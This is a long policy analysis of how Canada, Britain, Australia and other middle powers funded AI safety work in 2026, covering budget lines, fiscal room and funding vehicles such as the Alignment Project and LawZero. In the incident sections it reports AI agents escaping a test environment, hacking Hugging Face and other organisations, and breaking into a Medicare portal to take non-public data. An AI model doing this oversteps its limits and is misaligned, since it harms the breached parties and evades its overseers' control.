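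Fiscal rules also favour national AI programmes over safety work. A finance minister who has promised to balance day-to-day spending can more easily fund data centres, which count as capital spending, or company shares, which count as assets, than a team of evaluators, whose salaries are day-to-day spending.

### Canada's Budget 2026, line by line

The budget of 5 November 2026 contains most of the types of commitment an analyst has to distinguish. The amounts below come from Gowling WLG, which cites the budget pages for each.

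| Line | Amount | Period | Per year | Kind of commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Partnership on AI | C$6.2m | Four years from 2027-28 | C$1.55m | Cost of taking part |
| Fellowships for technical experts | C$17.6m | Five years | C$3.5m | Mostly people |
| Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission | C$176.3m, then C$29.3m a year | Five years from 2026-27 | C$35m | New regulator |
| Government Transformation Fund | About C$1bn | Five years from 2026-27 | C$200m | Government IT projects |
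| Strategic Response Fund, addition | C$1bn | Six years from 2028-29 | C$167m | Support for large industrial projects, including AI |
| Cohere | Up to C$1.6bn | Not given | Not applicable | Shares in a company |
| Access to 500 megawatts of computing | No price | Not given | Not known | Guarantees and purchase agreements |
| Technology Stability Board | No price | Not given | Not known | Intention to explore |

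The C$6.2 million for the Global Partnership is on page 272 of the budget. BetaKit (2026) reports the same sum and adds that it goes to ISED. It pays for Canada's "continued participation", so it maintains an existing membership. Canada and France founded the partnership to work on responsible AI generally, and only part of its work concerns severe risks from the most capable models. A strict count of money for international AI safety might include half of this sum or none of it.

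The stake of up to C$1.6 billion in Cohere is also on page 272, listed as already announced. It is about a thousand times the yearly payment to the partnership, but that ratio overstates its effect on the deficit. When a government buys shares, it exchanges cash for an asset of roughly equal value, so the deficit rises only by the interest on the borrowed money and any later loss on the shares. At an assumed borrowing rate of 3.5%, the interest would be C$56 million a year, or 36 times the payment to the partnership. The investment could end up costing nothing if the shares do well, but taxpayers would lose up to C$1.6 billion if Cohere fails.

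Nobody outside the deal can tell which is more likely. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit (2026) that the government had invested through the Canada Development Investment Corporation and would keep the terms confidential to protect its position in other negotiations. The cautious way to record the stake is on a separate line, at its maximum value, with no annual cost.

The 500 megawatts on page 273 is a measure of electrical capacity, not money. The government plans to use "backstops" and "offtake agreements". A backstop is a promise to cover some of the risk that a company's new data centre attracts too few customers. An offtake agreement is a promise to buy computing time, which Solomon said the government could resell to Canadian companies. He also said that ministers had not decided on the exact instruments. The final cost could be small if private demand is strong and very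 large if it isn't, so any dollar figure would be a guess.

The government intends to explore creating a Technology Stability Board, an international body that would develop shared safety standards, assess advanced models and coordinate responses to emerging risks. It is the budget item closest to international AI safety work, but neither Gowling WLG nor BetaKit lists any money for it. A separate Canadian-German investment in LawZero, a Montréal research organisation, has a stated amount, but the two governments had already announced it in September.

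#### Is the strategy worth C$2.3 billion or C$2.7 billion?

Sources cite both totals. *Canada's AI strategy contains $2.3 billion in spending* (Riehl, 2026) gave the lower one on launch day, and *Amii gets share of federal funding in AI strategy* (Swensrude, 2026) repeated it five days later. The launch statement from the Prime Minister's Office (2026) contained no total. The higher figure came later, and Gowling WLG, which takes it from page 271 of the budget, describes it as the strategy's "initial investment".

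Adding up the priced items helps to explain the lower figure:

| Item | C$ million |
|---|---|
| Compute Access Fund, which helps companies pay for computing | 700 |
| Canadian Tech Growth Fund | 500 |
| Regional Artificial Intelligence Initiative | 500 |
| Health mission | 200 |
| Commercialisation of research | 130 |
| Health Sector Data Space | 100 |
| VITAL, a hospital data platform | 100 |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | 50 |
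| Creative Technology Program | 50 |
| CanCode, digital skills for children | 30 |
| **Total** | **2,360** |

This is close enough to C$2.3 billion to suggest that the press figure was reached in a similar way. It leaves out about 70 new research chairs and the renewal of a standards programme, which have no separate price and could account for part of the remaining C$0.4 billion. It also leaves out C$500 million in financing from the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada, which would push the total past C$2.8 billion.

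The budget's C$2.7 billion is the better figure to quote because it is more recent and comes from the department that controls the money, though no one has published a reconciliation of the two totals. The difference hardly matters for AI safety, because the safety institute's C$50 million is about 2% of either total.

Readers who search for the numbers alone can also mistake one budget item for another. In BetaKit's summary of the budget, C$2.7 billion is for the Defence Industrial Strategy and C$2.3 billion is for military drones.

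### Estimating what a government could add

A government's room for new spending can be estimated as the improvement in its forecast since the last budget, minus what ministers have already promised out of that improvement. The final year of the forecast is a better guide than the first, because a permanent programme has to fit into the year with the least room.

Canada publishes enough to do this. A table from the Parliamentary Budget Office, the legislature's independent budget watchdog, shows what happened between the November 2025 budget and the update of April 2026 (in billions of Canadian dollars):

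| | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the forecast | 15.7 | 10.7 | 8.6 | 7.6 |
| New measures | 15.7 | 10.3 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| Left over | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The forecast improved by C$42.6 billion over these four years, and the government committed C$41.5 billion of it, or 97%. Kavcic wrote that new programme announcements had "fully soaked up" the gain.

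The same thing happened in the autumn on a larger scale. On 20 October, Giswold, Kpekou Tossou and colleagues (2026), in *Economic and Fiscal Outlook*, estimated that higher revenue had created C$15.5 billion more room in 2026-27 than they had forecast in June, with the gain shrinking to C$3.4 billion in 2030-31. In the budget the government presented sixteen days later, Western Standard counted nearly C$159 billion of new revenue and savings over five years and nearly C$142 billion of new measures, so ministers committed about 89% of the gain. HeadTopics reports that Carney chose to spend the windfall instead of saving it.

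Little room was left in the final year, 2030-31. In April the government expected a deficit of C$53.2 billion for that year, and in November it expected C$52.9 billion, an improvement of C$0.3 billion.

A request for C$20 million a year for international AI safety work would equal 0.04% of the deficit in 2030-31, but about 7% of that year's improvement. Advocates will prefer the smaller figure because it makes the request look negligible. The larger one, which finance officials will prefer, is closer to how budgets work, because officials spend most of their time on changes to the plan and take the bulk of it as given.

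The 2026 budget gives the finance department C$3.5 million over two years to oversee changes to state-owned companies, and gives the agency Invest in Canada C$181.4 million over four years, or about C$45 million a year. A request for C$20 million a year is well within the range that ministers approved. That does not make approval likely, but it rules out the explanation that Canada could not afford the money.

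The same method works elsewhere if the finance ministry or an independent watchdog publishes forecasts on a comparable basis. The middle step is usually the hardest, because governments announce new measures between budgets and do not always say which forecast already includes them.

### Why a ministry can refuse a million dollars

Ministry officials work within a spending ceiling that the finance ministry sets for their department, rather than with the national total. The ceiling covers everything the department does, so a new programme needs either a decision from the centre of government to raise it or an offsetting cut to an existing programme.

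ISED, which will manage Canada's payment to the Global Partnership, has to make larger spending cuts each year. *Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada’s 2026-27 Departmental Plan* lists reductions of C$723.8 million in 2026-27, C$795 million in 2027-28 and C$936.5 million in 2028-29. The partnership's C$1.55 million begins in 2027-28, when ISED must save more than C$500 elsewhere for every dollar it receives for the partnership. An AI safety programme proposed that year without new funding would require further cuts in the department.

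Most other departments face similar cuts. In *Warnings from the front lines of federal cuts*, Macdonald (2026) puts these at C$54 billion over four years. Champagne has spoken of C$60 billion in savings.

Staff limits can stop a programme even when it has funding. HeadTopics' *Federal government to spend $1 billion on AI and digital transformation* (2026) reports that Canada is cutting its public service by 10% and had 332,000 federal employees by August 2026, down from a peak of 368,000. The target is about 330,000 by the end of 2028-29, according to Castanet's *Budget pledges to shrink size of public service by 40,000*. The government has therefore made nearly all the planned reduction with more than two years to go, which could ease the pressure on hiring. But it has also approved early retirement for nearly 9,700 employees and will cut departments' operating budgets by C$100 million a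 year to match. A department may therefore lose the funding for a specialist's salary when that specialist retires under the scheme.

Adding twenty AI evaluators would not visibly change a workforce of 332,000, but twenty posts would matter a great deal to a director who has just lost that many and been told to keep the remaining services running. Funding a university or an international body to do the work avoids adding the evaluators to the government's headcount, though someone in the ministry still has to manage the grant.

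Expiry dates create another risk. Champagne distinguishes between programmes that the government has decided to cut and "sunsetters", which end unless ministers renew them. Canada's money for the Global Partnership covers four years, so it will be a sunsetter in 2030-31. A government can then leave the partnership by not renewing the money, without cutting anything.

### Is money the limit?

The sums involved are so small that money seems an unlikely obstacle. Several pieces of evidence suggest instead that ministers have not decided to put AI safety ahead of other issues, and that their officials lack the staff and time to prepare a proposal.

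Canada had extra revenue twice in 2026 and spent nearly all of it both times. If money had been the limit, most areas that were short of it should have received some increase, but the increases were much more selective. In the plans for 2026-27, Global News found about 85 departments losing C$31 billion between them and 40 gaining C$23 billion. Shafqat Ali, the minister in charge of the Treasury Board, objected that the analysis compared "apples to oranges", partly because many programmes get their money later in the year. His objection casts doubt on the exact totals but hardly on the direction of the changes, since the government itself says it is moving money towards defence and capital.

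Britain and Canada both have heavy debts and have made similar promises to NATO, but they gave safety very different shares of their AI money. The British AI Security Institute's £240 million is 12% of the £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, while the Canadian institute's C$50 million is about 2% of the funding for the national strategy. The true gap is probably smaller than sixfold, because the packages contain different things and the Canadian sum adds to earlier funding. Britain's extra £120 million in October 2026 also shows that a chancellor can raise a spending limit that looks fixed.

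Norway has the oil fund and very little need to worry about interest payments. Its ministers have publicly taken up frontier AI safety but have not committed a sum. Norway seems to have both money and political attention, which suggests that a specific proposal with a price can also be missing. The international institution that Norway and Finland want governments to explore has no price, so a finance ministry can't budget for it. Canada's Technology Stability Board is in the same position.

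The same argument could be made for every small programme. ISED has to save C$795 million in 2027-28. If its programmes each cost C$1.55 million, it would have to close 513 of them, and the manager of each could truthfully say that it costs the country 14 minutes of debt interest. A finance minister who accepted this argument for one programme would have to accept it for all 513. Treasuries therefore insist on ceilings and offsets even for trivial amounts, to protect the rule from such exceptions.

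This reply correctly shows that a government could pay for a small AI safety programme, but it gives no reason to prefer that programme to one on rural broadband or salmon. Most of the original claim also still holds. If 513 small programmes are competing and the government could afford any one of them but not all, the shortage of money forces ministers to rank them and choose which to keep.

Whether money is the limit depends on who is deciding. It is for a director in ISED, because the department's ceiling is falling and the director can't raise it. For the cabinet, which moved C$142 billion in one budget, a request for C$20 million is almost entirely a question of priority. An official who says "there is no money" is therefore usually right about the department but may be quite wrong about the government as a whole.

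Whether money is an obstacle also depends on the amount. Canada approved several new spending lines of up to about C$45 million a year in a budget that the government presents as disciplined. A permanent programme of C$300 million a year would have used up the improvement in the 2030-31 deficit. Somewhere between those two figures, cost starts to matter even to a willing cabinet, and a large international institution paid for by a few middle powers could easily reach that level. Plans to share test results, support a scientific assessment or fund a few dozen researchers would stay well below it.

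## What moves a government to pay

A cabinet might give international AI safety work higher priority because of an incident at home, fears for national security, dependence on the United States, the wish to host or lead an institution, the interests of domestic industry, public opinion, or a minister who takes up the subject. Three decisions from autumn 2026 give some evidence about which of these factors lead governments to provide funding.

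| Case | What came before | What governments did | New money for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI incidents over the summer, then a software flaw that closed websites on 22 October | Announced a funding package on 24 October | £120m for AISI |
| Australia | An OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal in June, and ministers learned of it in September | Proposed a regulator and new offences on 10 November | None reported so far |
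| Finland, Norway and 18 other countries | The same summer's incidents | Signed a call for control of frontier AI on 21 September | None in the text |

When a government funds something shortly after an incident, the timing alone is weak evidence that the incident caused the funding. Ministers may have made the decision months earlier and used the incident as an occasion to announce it. It helps to check whether the plan is older than the incident and whether governments without such an incident did the same. The cost matters too, because a prime minister can sign a declaration without having to find any money for it. Three cases that made the news can't show how often incidents lead to funding, because they leave out the incidents that governments ignored.

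### Britain paid mainly for its own defences

On 22 October 2026, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Paul reported that 32 British government services went offline temporarily, and that the National Cyber Security Centre worked with OpenAI, whose technology had found the flaws, to limit the damage. Two days later, HM Treasury published the package that includes the extra £120 million for AISI.

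The priced items in the Treasury's announcement add up to £621 million:

| Purpose | Items | £ million | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | AI Biosecurity Lab (100), surveillance and medical countermeasures (65) | 165 | 27% |
| Cyber defence | Centre for finding vulnerabilities (70), National Cyber Shield (60) | 130 | 21% |
| Testing AI models | AISI | 120 | 19% |
| British AI companies and chips | Sovereign AI Fund (60), research procurement (60), chip design academy (18) | 138 | 22% |
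| Adoption and economic effects | Regional partnerships (30), AI Economics Institute (23), challenge prize (15) | 68 | 11% |

techUK's total of more than £700 million is higher, probably in part because the Budget itself, four days later, contained further items such as the National Agentic Security Unit.

Biosecurity and cyber defence, the items that most clearly protect Britain, together get £295 million, which is nearly half of the package and about two and a half times what AISI gets. Their true share is slightly higher because the Treasury gave no sum for a new government cyber centre in Manchester. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) described the money as "largely geared towards" defence against health and security threats from AI. Those purposes account for two-thirds of the package if AISI is included.

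Some of the defensive spending could help other countries. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) promises faster work on vaccines and treatments to benefit "the UK and the world". That benefit depends on what the lab discovers and how widely Britain shares it. The extra money for AISI is closer to international AI safety work. But if the institute divides it as it seems to divide its existing funding, only about 7% (£8 million, or a little over 1% of the package) will pay for grants abroad or direct cooperation.

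The PHP flaw cannot have produced all this, because the Treasury could hardly have put together eleven priced items in two days, nor could the Cabinet Office have secured up to £200 million of contributions from two American companies in that time. Ministers were also already paying for cyber defence when the websites went down, and at least one of the items is much older. In the spring the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was "laying the groundwork" for a national cyber shield, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*. The government's press release for the same speech, *Call to action for AI companies to work with UK Government*, promised £90 million to strengthen the cyber defences of small and medium-sized businesses.

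The summer's incidents had more time to influence the decision. In July OpenAI said its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI software, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had hacked other organisations during testing, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Officials could have cited any of these incidents in a funding bid. The best evidence of whether they did would be AISI's request to the Treasury, with its date and any change in the sum after July.

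Ministers had also been treating AI safety as a security matter for well over a year. In February 2025, when the institute changed its name, a minister told the Commons that its research would be "shared with our allies", according to Parallel Parliament's record of the day's proceedings, *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025). A security argument gives a chancellor a familiar reason to pay. It allows for international cooperation but favours allies over other countries. It also makes AISI compete for funding with laboratories and cyber centres whose benefits are easier to explain to British voters.

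### Australia answered the Medicare breach with laws

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent with the task of researching medical spending hacked into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament:

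- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had documented the breach, after a review of billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message the next afternoon.
- **15 September:** Government analysts confirmed the vulnerability.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach, nine days after the email.

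A foreign company's agent was inside a health system that every voter knows, and the government heard nothing about it for almost three months. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, but the incident still gives advocates a very clear example to use in arguing for more funding. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) reported that experts called for more money and staff for the institute and the new Office of AI.

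The government's main response came on 10 November. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a planned regulator that could fine AI companies if they hide security incidents or refuse independent checks of their models. Ministers accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is for agencies to consider criminal penalties, including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. The Department of Home Affairs also ordered a stocktake of vulnerable government systems by March 2027, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*.

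The institute seems to have received no new money so far. It still has just under A$30 million over four years, which the government set aside six months before the breach, and under the new plan it would also carry out the independent assessments of AI models. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the people who would do this testing: "Where are those people in the plan?" According to iTnews, the budget update that funded the institute also provided A$225.2 million over four years for the government's own use of AI, more than seven times the institute's funding.

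The government could still provide money later, since a regulator needs staff. The first regular opportunity is the mid-year budget update, which the government usually publishes shortly before Christmas, and the main budget follows in 2027. Laws probably came first because AI companies, rather than taxpayers, pay most of the cost of reporting incidents and opening their models to testers.

Even the laws were partly under way before the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, knew of the breach. In July, two months before he found out, he announced the Office of AI and promised legislation on national AI standards for early 2027 (Information Age, *Govt to introduce AI, data centre laws in policy pivot*). That announcement dealt largely with data centres, energy, jobs and copyright. The November plan added a safety regulator and mandatory reporting of security incidents, and reporting was what had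 gone wrong in the Medicare case. These additions are better evidence of the breach's influence than the dates alone, although incidents elsewhere that summer might have led to a tougher plan anyway.

Britain provided the money, although Australia had the more direct incident. This may be because Britain had a large, established institute ready to spend it and a trade body lobbying on the institute's behalf, whereas Australia's institute was in its first year. If so, an incident does most to help secure funding where a request is already pending.

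### Twenty countries signed a call without a budget

According to the official page of the President of the Republic of Finland, leaders or foreign ministers of these twenty countries, together with the president of the European Commission, had signed the call by 21 September:

- **Nordic and Baltic countries:** Norway, Finland, Denmark, Iceland, Estonia and Latvia
- **Other European countries:** Germany, Ireland, Moldova, the Netherlands and Spain
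- **Asia, the Middle East and the Pacific:** Australia, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates
- **Africa and North America:** Kenya, South Africa and Canada

The call is for companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model, and for governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that "countries across all regions" have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation. Providing that access would cost money, but there is nothing in the text about who should pay or how much.

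Britain, France, Japan and South Korea are not on the list. The official page gives no reasons for any absence, and the call stayed open for later endorsements, so a missing name is not a refusal. Several explanations seem plausible, but each has an exception:

- **Reliance on American defence.** This could explain Britain, Japan and South Korea. But Germany, Canada and Australia also rely on the United States, and they signed.
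- **A domestic AI industry.** France has Mistral AI and Britain has Google DeepMind's headquarters, so both might be wary of mandatory testing. Canada, the home of Cohere, signed anyway.
- **Standing in the United Nations.** None of the five permanent members of the Security Council signed. Britain and France may see less need for a new institution, or may not want to join one without the United States and China. This doesn't explain Japan and South Korea.
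- **Doubts about the text.** In February 2025 Britain refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. It complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal sufficiently with national security. The 2026 call leaves the proposed institution just as undefined, but that complaint was about a different document.

The reasons for signing are easier to find. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, wrote that the risks cross borders and that "effective safeguards will require international cooperation". Australia's government cited the Medicare breach to support its decision to join. The breach probably did not cause that decision, because Albanese's office learned of it only two days before the call came out, and twenty governments would normally need longer to agree on a text.

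Three of the signatories, Canada, Norway and Australia, have since made AI announcements, but none included a sum for the proposed institution. In September, Canada and Germany announced an investment in the research organisation LawZero, but nothing connects it to the call.

Signatures are a poor guide to spending. Of the ten members of the international testing network, only Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore signed the text. Britain did not, yet it spends several times as much per head on its institute as Australia does. Advocates can cite a signature when they ask a ministry what it plans to do about its promise, but a finance ministry that never approved the text has no obligation to fund that promise.

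### Dependence on the United States

Middle powers depend on the United States for trade, defence and access to AI models, and each of these gives Washington some influence over their AI policy. In June 2025, Canada dropped a digital services tax that would have fallen mainly on American companies, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. Having given up that revenue, Canada will think carefully before it imposes new requirements on OpenAI.

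But this kind of pressure applies more to rules than to research. A tax or a fine takes money from an American company, whereas a grant for testing methods does not, and the company may even find the results useful. Dependence could therefore make funding more attractive, because it lets a government act on AI risk without provoking a dispute. Australia, however, still plans penalties for American AI companies, even though it is counting on American nuclear-powered submarines for its future defence. That plan will face a harder test when the bill reaches parliament.

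Access to models is the form of dependence that most directly affects AI safety work, because an institute can't test a model it can't use. Britain's package relies heavily on this access, since up to two-thirds of the biosecurity lab's £300 million is to come from OpenAI and Anthropic. Reuters reports that Anthropic had more than $12 billion (about £9 billion) in operating expenses last year, so the entire British package is worth less than 7% of that. With a package that size, Britain can pay to examine such models but has little prospect of building equivalents.

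Ben Spencer, the opposition Conservatives' spokesman on AI, called the package a "shopping list of projects" and asked whether closer alignment with EU rules might obstruct British access to American technology, according to The News International's *World's first AI-powered lab aims to prevent future pandemics*. Any British minister who wants to join an international scheme that Washington dislikes will have to answer the same question about access to American technology.

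iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes Australian advice that departments "do not need access to the most advanced frontier AI models to stay protected" and should fix neglected basics first. That advice is sensible for a department defending its website, but it doesn't help an institute whose job is to find out what the newest models can do.

The British and Australian governments also respond to dependence on foreign AI by spending on domestic AI. Narayan justified the British package partly by saying, "We cannot afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas." In July Albanese warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". If an official argues that a country relies too much on American models, the treasury may agree but fund computing capacity instead of safety research.

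### Prestige and domestic industry

The Cabinet Office presents the biosecurity lab as the first dedicated organisation of its kind in the world, designed to make Britain the leader in the field. The Treasury makes a similar claim for the AI Economics Institute, and Albanese has called Australia "a first mover in this space". A minister can name, open and visit a new institution, but has far fewer such opportunities when contributing to a programme in another country, even if the contribution does more good per pound. Governments that want to lead therefore favour projects they can host, and an advocate for a shared programme may do better by offering each country a visible part of it.

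Chairing an international group also gives a government an occasion to pay. The Treasury says the AI Economics Institute will support international research during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Norway will chair the Nordic-Baltic digital group in the same year. A presidency sets a deadline by which ministers want something to announce, though that could just as easily be another declaration as a fund.

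Industry gives governments a commercial reason to spend on safety. The Treasury argues that protection against AI threats will give investors "confidence to build here" and encourage other firms to adopt AI. Jordan Cummins, a director at the CBI, Britain's main business lobby, agreed that firms will adopt AI faster when they are confident it is safe. This argument supports testing, and it works even with officials who doubt the more extreme risks.

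It supports direct help for companies at least as well. In October British AI firms and chip design received £138 million, slightly more than AISI. The chancellor, John Healey, had also launched a separate contest at a meeting of G20 finance ministers. *100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* describes the contest as a way to help British firms "start here, scale here and win globally".

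Australia's commercial interest lies more in attracting foreign companies. OpenAI is involved in building a huge data centre outside Sydney, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), and Albanese went to California to meet technology leaders the same week his office learned of the breach. The government wants these companies both to invest and to follow its rules. A publicly funded institute that reassures voters may help it get both, which is a commercial argument for the larger budget experts have requested.

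### What voters want

Albanese says that "social licence is absolutely critical", meaning that AI companies need public acceptance. The Straits Times reports a growing backlash in Australia, where many people question the companies' ethics and the environmental effects of their data centres. It also reports a dispute over whether companies may train chatbots on copyrighted work. In Britain, Healey said he shared "the concerns of working people", and his package included £23 million over three years to study AI's effects on jobs and the economy.

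These remarks are indirect evidence, because ministers choose which public worries to mention. The remarks still suggest that ministers feel pressure mostly over jobs, electricity and artists' income. A government can respond to all of these at home. A voter who fears for her job may be glad that experts in several countries are testing AI models, but the testing doesn't address her complaint.

Opinion polls could give firmer evidence if pollsters asked the right question. A properly drawn sample of 1,000 adults has a margin of error of about three percentage points, and the wording can easily change the result by more than that. Most people will probably agree that the government should "do more to make AI safe", because agreeing requires no trade-off. Asking whether it should spend £60 million more a year on testing AI instead of on hospitals would come closer to the choice a chancellor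 faces. It is also useful to ask people to name the most important issues facing the country, since 80% of voters can support a cause that almost none of them base their vote on.

An advocate who takes a poll to a minister should bring the full question, the sample size, the interview dates and the name of whoever paid for it, because officials will ask for them. The dates matter because a poll from the week after the Medicare story broke would probably show more alarm than one from the following summer, and a permanent programme has to keep its funding even when alarm is lower.

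### Ministers who take up the subject

Narayan has been the British package's most visible defender. He told an interviewer that the main political divide is between people who are passive about AI and people who shape it in the public interest (LBC, *Tech tycoons must not be allowed to ‘let rip’ with AI*). He can use this argument to defend spending on safety and on British AI companies, which helps in a government that wants both.

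It is unclear how much the AI minister contributed to the funding, since he would be expected to promote an AI package whoever had proposed it. The other cases suggest that a leader's support isn't enough. Norway's prime minister and Finland's president led the September call in person, and Australia's prime minister supported it in a speech at the United Nations, but none of them has attached a budget to it. In Britain, the finance minister announced the money. One case can't prove that the finance minister's involvement made the difference, but it is plausible, because a busy prime minister may leave the details to a treasury that hasn't been persuaded.

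A political champion may matter most at the start. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the British institute in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. The Labour technology secretary who renamed it had also left the post by October 2026, when the government raised the institute's funding. By 2024 the institute had staff, agreements with AI companies and a line in the department's accounts, so a new minister with no interest in AI safety would have had to decide to end it. Norway's proposed institution has none of these yet, and it could disappear if Støre lost interest, without anyone having to cut a budget.

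## Choosing what to fund, and what it costs

The institution that Norway and Finland want does not exist yet, but governments can already support AI safety work in other ways. The smallest commitment is a few people's time, while an inspectorate as large as the nuclear one would cost nearly $500 million a year.

| Vehicle | Legal form | Who decides how to use the money | Yearly cost | Time to start |
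|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange between two institutes | Non-binding partnership | The two institutes | Staff time, often under $1m | Weeks or months |
| Joint research fund | Grant programme run by one government body | That body, with outside advisers | £27m for one round | Seven months from launch to first grants |
| Joint funding of one laboratory | Agreement with a non-profit | The laboratory's board, within the terms of the agreement | C$60m if C$300m covers five years | Seven months from first promise to an announced sum |
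| Scientific assessment | Secretariat hosted by a government, or a UN resolution | The expert authors | Perhaps $4m to $12m | About six months to an interim report |
| Oversight body | Treaty | Member states | $100m to $500m | Three years or more |

Amounts in dollars are US dollars unless marked, at about $1.34 to the pound and C$1.38 to the dollar.

### Exchanges between institutes

Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes in October 2026 without naming a funding amount. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out the governments' commitments to regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them, and to joint work on standards. The governments will also "explore" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

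The most valuable part may be the arrangement for secrets, which lets sensitive reports go through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A research fund that publishes its results can't handle such reports, and a country without such an alliance can't buy access to them. For the cost of a few salaries, Canada may learn early that a new model can break into its systems, while a country like Kenya benefits only if someone decides to tell it.

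International AI safety exchanges usually fail quietly, when the two people running them get busy and stop arranging calls, though the partnership still formally exists. A ministry can guard against this cheaply by paying for two dedicated posts and naming one result it expects each year, such as a joint evaluation of a particular model.

### A joint research fund

Alignment research is work on making AI systems act as their developers intend, even when they become more capable than the people checking them. The Alignment Project, led by Britain's AISI, is the main fund through which several governments jointly support this research. It opened on 30 July 2025, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and awarded its first grants on 20 February 2026.

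The fund grew from £15.9 million in July 2025 to more than £27 million by February, as the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The money supports 60 projects in eight countries. That averages about £450,000 per grant, and grants range from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get cloud computing and advice from AISI's scientists.

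The UK government invited contributors to offer research grants, computing or venture funding for alignment start-ups, so they do not all have to pay cash. This flexibility helps attract partners but makes the total harder to interpret.

#### What Canada and Australia paid

Canada's safety institute contributed C$1 million (about £550,000) through the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which already ran one of the institute's two research programmes. The Government of Canada (2025) announced the contribution on the day the fund opened. The contribution is about 2% of the £27 million and would cover slightly more than one average grant.

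The list of funders includes Australia but gives no amount for it. Australia's institute had A$3.5 million for its first financial year, so a payment equal to Canada's would have taken nearly a third of that.

The best measure of Canada's C$1 million is the one or two extra projects it made possible. An advocate could truthfully tell a Canadian minister that other funders put in almost fifty dollars for each one from Canada, but this would be slightly misleading because they would have paid most of that money anyway.

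*UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. If that count is right, about one applicant in thirteen got a grant. Many of the rejected applications were presumably weak, but the best 20 or 30 of them were probably close in quality to the weakest that were funded. A fund that keeps applications like these on a reserve list can use new money within weeks.

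Canada gets less for its money than a shareholder would. The announcements describe no vote for contributing governments on individual grants, and researchers in countries that paid nothing could apply for funding. Canada gained a place in the coalition and a relationship with the people who run the largest pool of projects in the field. A finance ministry may consider this a small return, although the low cost makes it easier to accept.

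#### The missing second round

In February 2026 the British government said a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By mid-August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) stated on the project's website, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". The institute expected to run other academic grant programmes and gave no reason for the change.

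The delay lowers the average yearly cost, since one round of £27 million with nothing the following year comes to about £13.5 million a year. But a mathematician who moves into alignment on a £450,000 grant needs to know whether there will be another, and a university will hesitate to hire people who depend on a fund that may not reopen.

Governments that joined the fund had no evident way to keep the second round on schedule. Partners in a joint programme depend on the priorities of the institute that runs it, and AISI had much other work in the summer of 2026. In return for more money than Canada gave, a contributor could ask AISI to commit to fixed annual rounds. It could instead give its share to an intermediary that can run a round without AISI.

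Private funders can move faster. Astralis Foundation planned to allocate around $10 million through its 2026 call on middle powers, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and promised final decisions within eight weeks. A ministry could pay into a programme like that, but would first need to satisfy its auditors that a private grant-maker is allowed to choose who gets public money.

### Joint funding of one laboratory

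In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced a much larger commitment to a single organisation, with up to C$300 million for LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded in June 2025. Germany pays half, about €100 million, according to an AFP report published by Unternehmen-Heute, *Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben*.

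LawZero is trying to build "Scientist AI", which is meant to estimate what is true and explain its reasoning without having goals of its own. Today's leading AI systems, by contrast, increasingly act as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps with little supervision. A developer could use Scientist AI to check an agent's proposed action before the agent carries it out. If this works, any country could use Scientist AI as a safeguard on models it did not build and cannot inspect.

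#### The terms

LawZero (2026) put the funding at "up to" C$300 million for researchers, a new office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada. The announcement included no payment schedule, conditions or rule about what LawZero must publish.

Without a schedule, the yearly cost is uncertain. The two governments would together pay C$60 million a year over five years, in equal shares, or C$100 million a year over three. A staff of 200 at C$250,000 each, including overheads, would cost LawZero C$50 million a year. That would leave C$10 million a year for computing under the five-year schedule, or C$50 million under the three-year one.

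The German ministry says its money will support research at LawZero's German site, and the computing centre will be in Canada. The joint investment may look like two national grants to the same organisation. Spending the money this way makes approval easier, because each minister can point to jobs and equipment at home. But LawZero must then divide its team between two continents for reasons that have little to do with the research.

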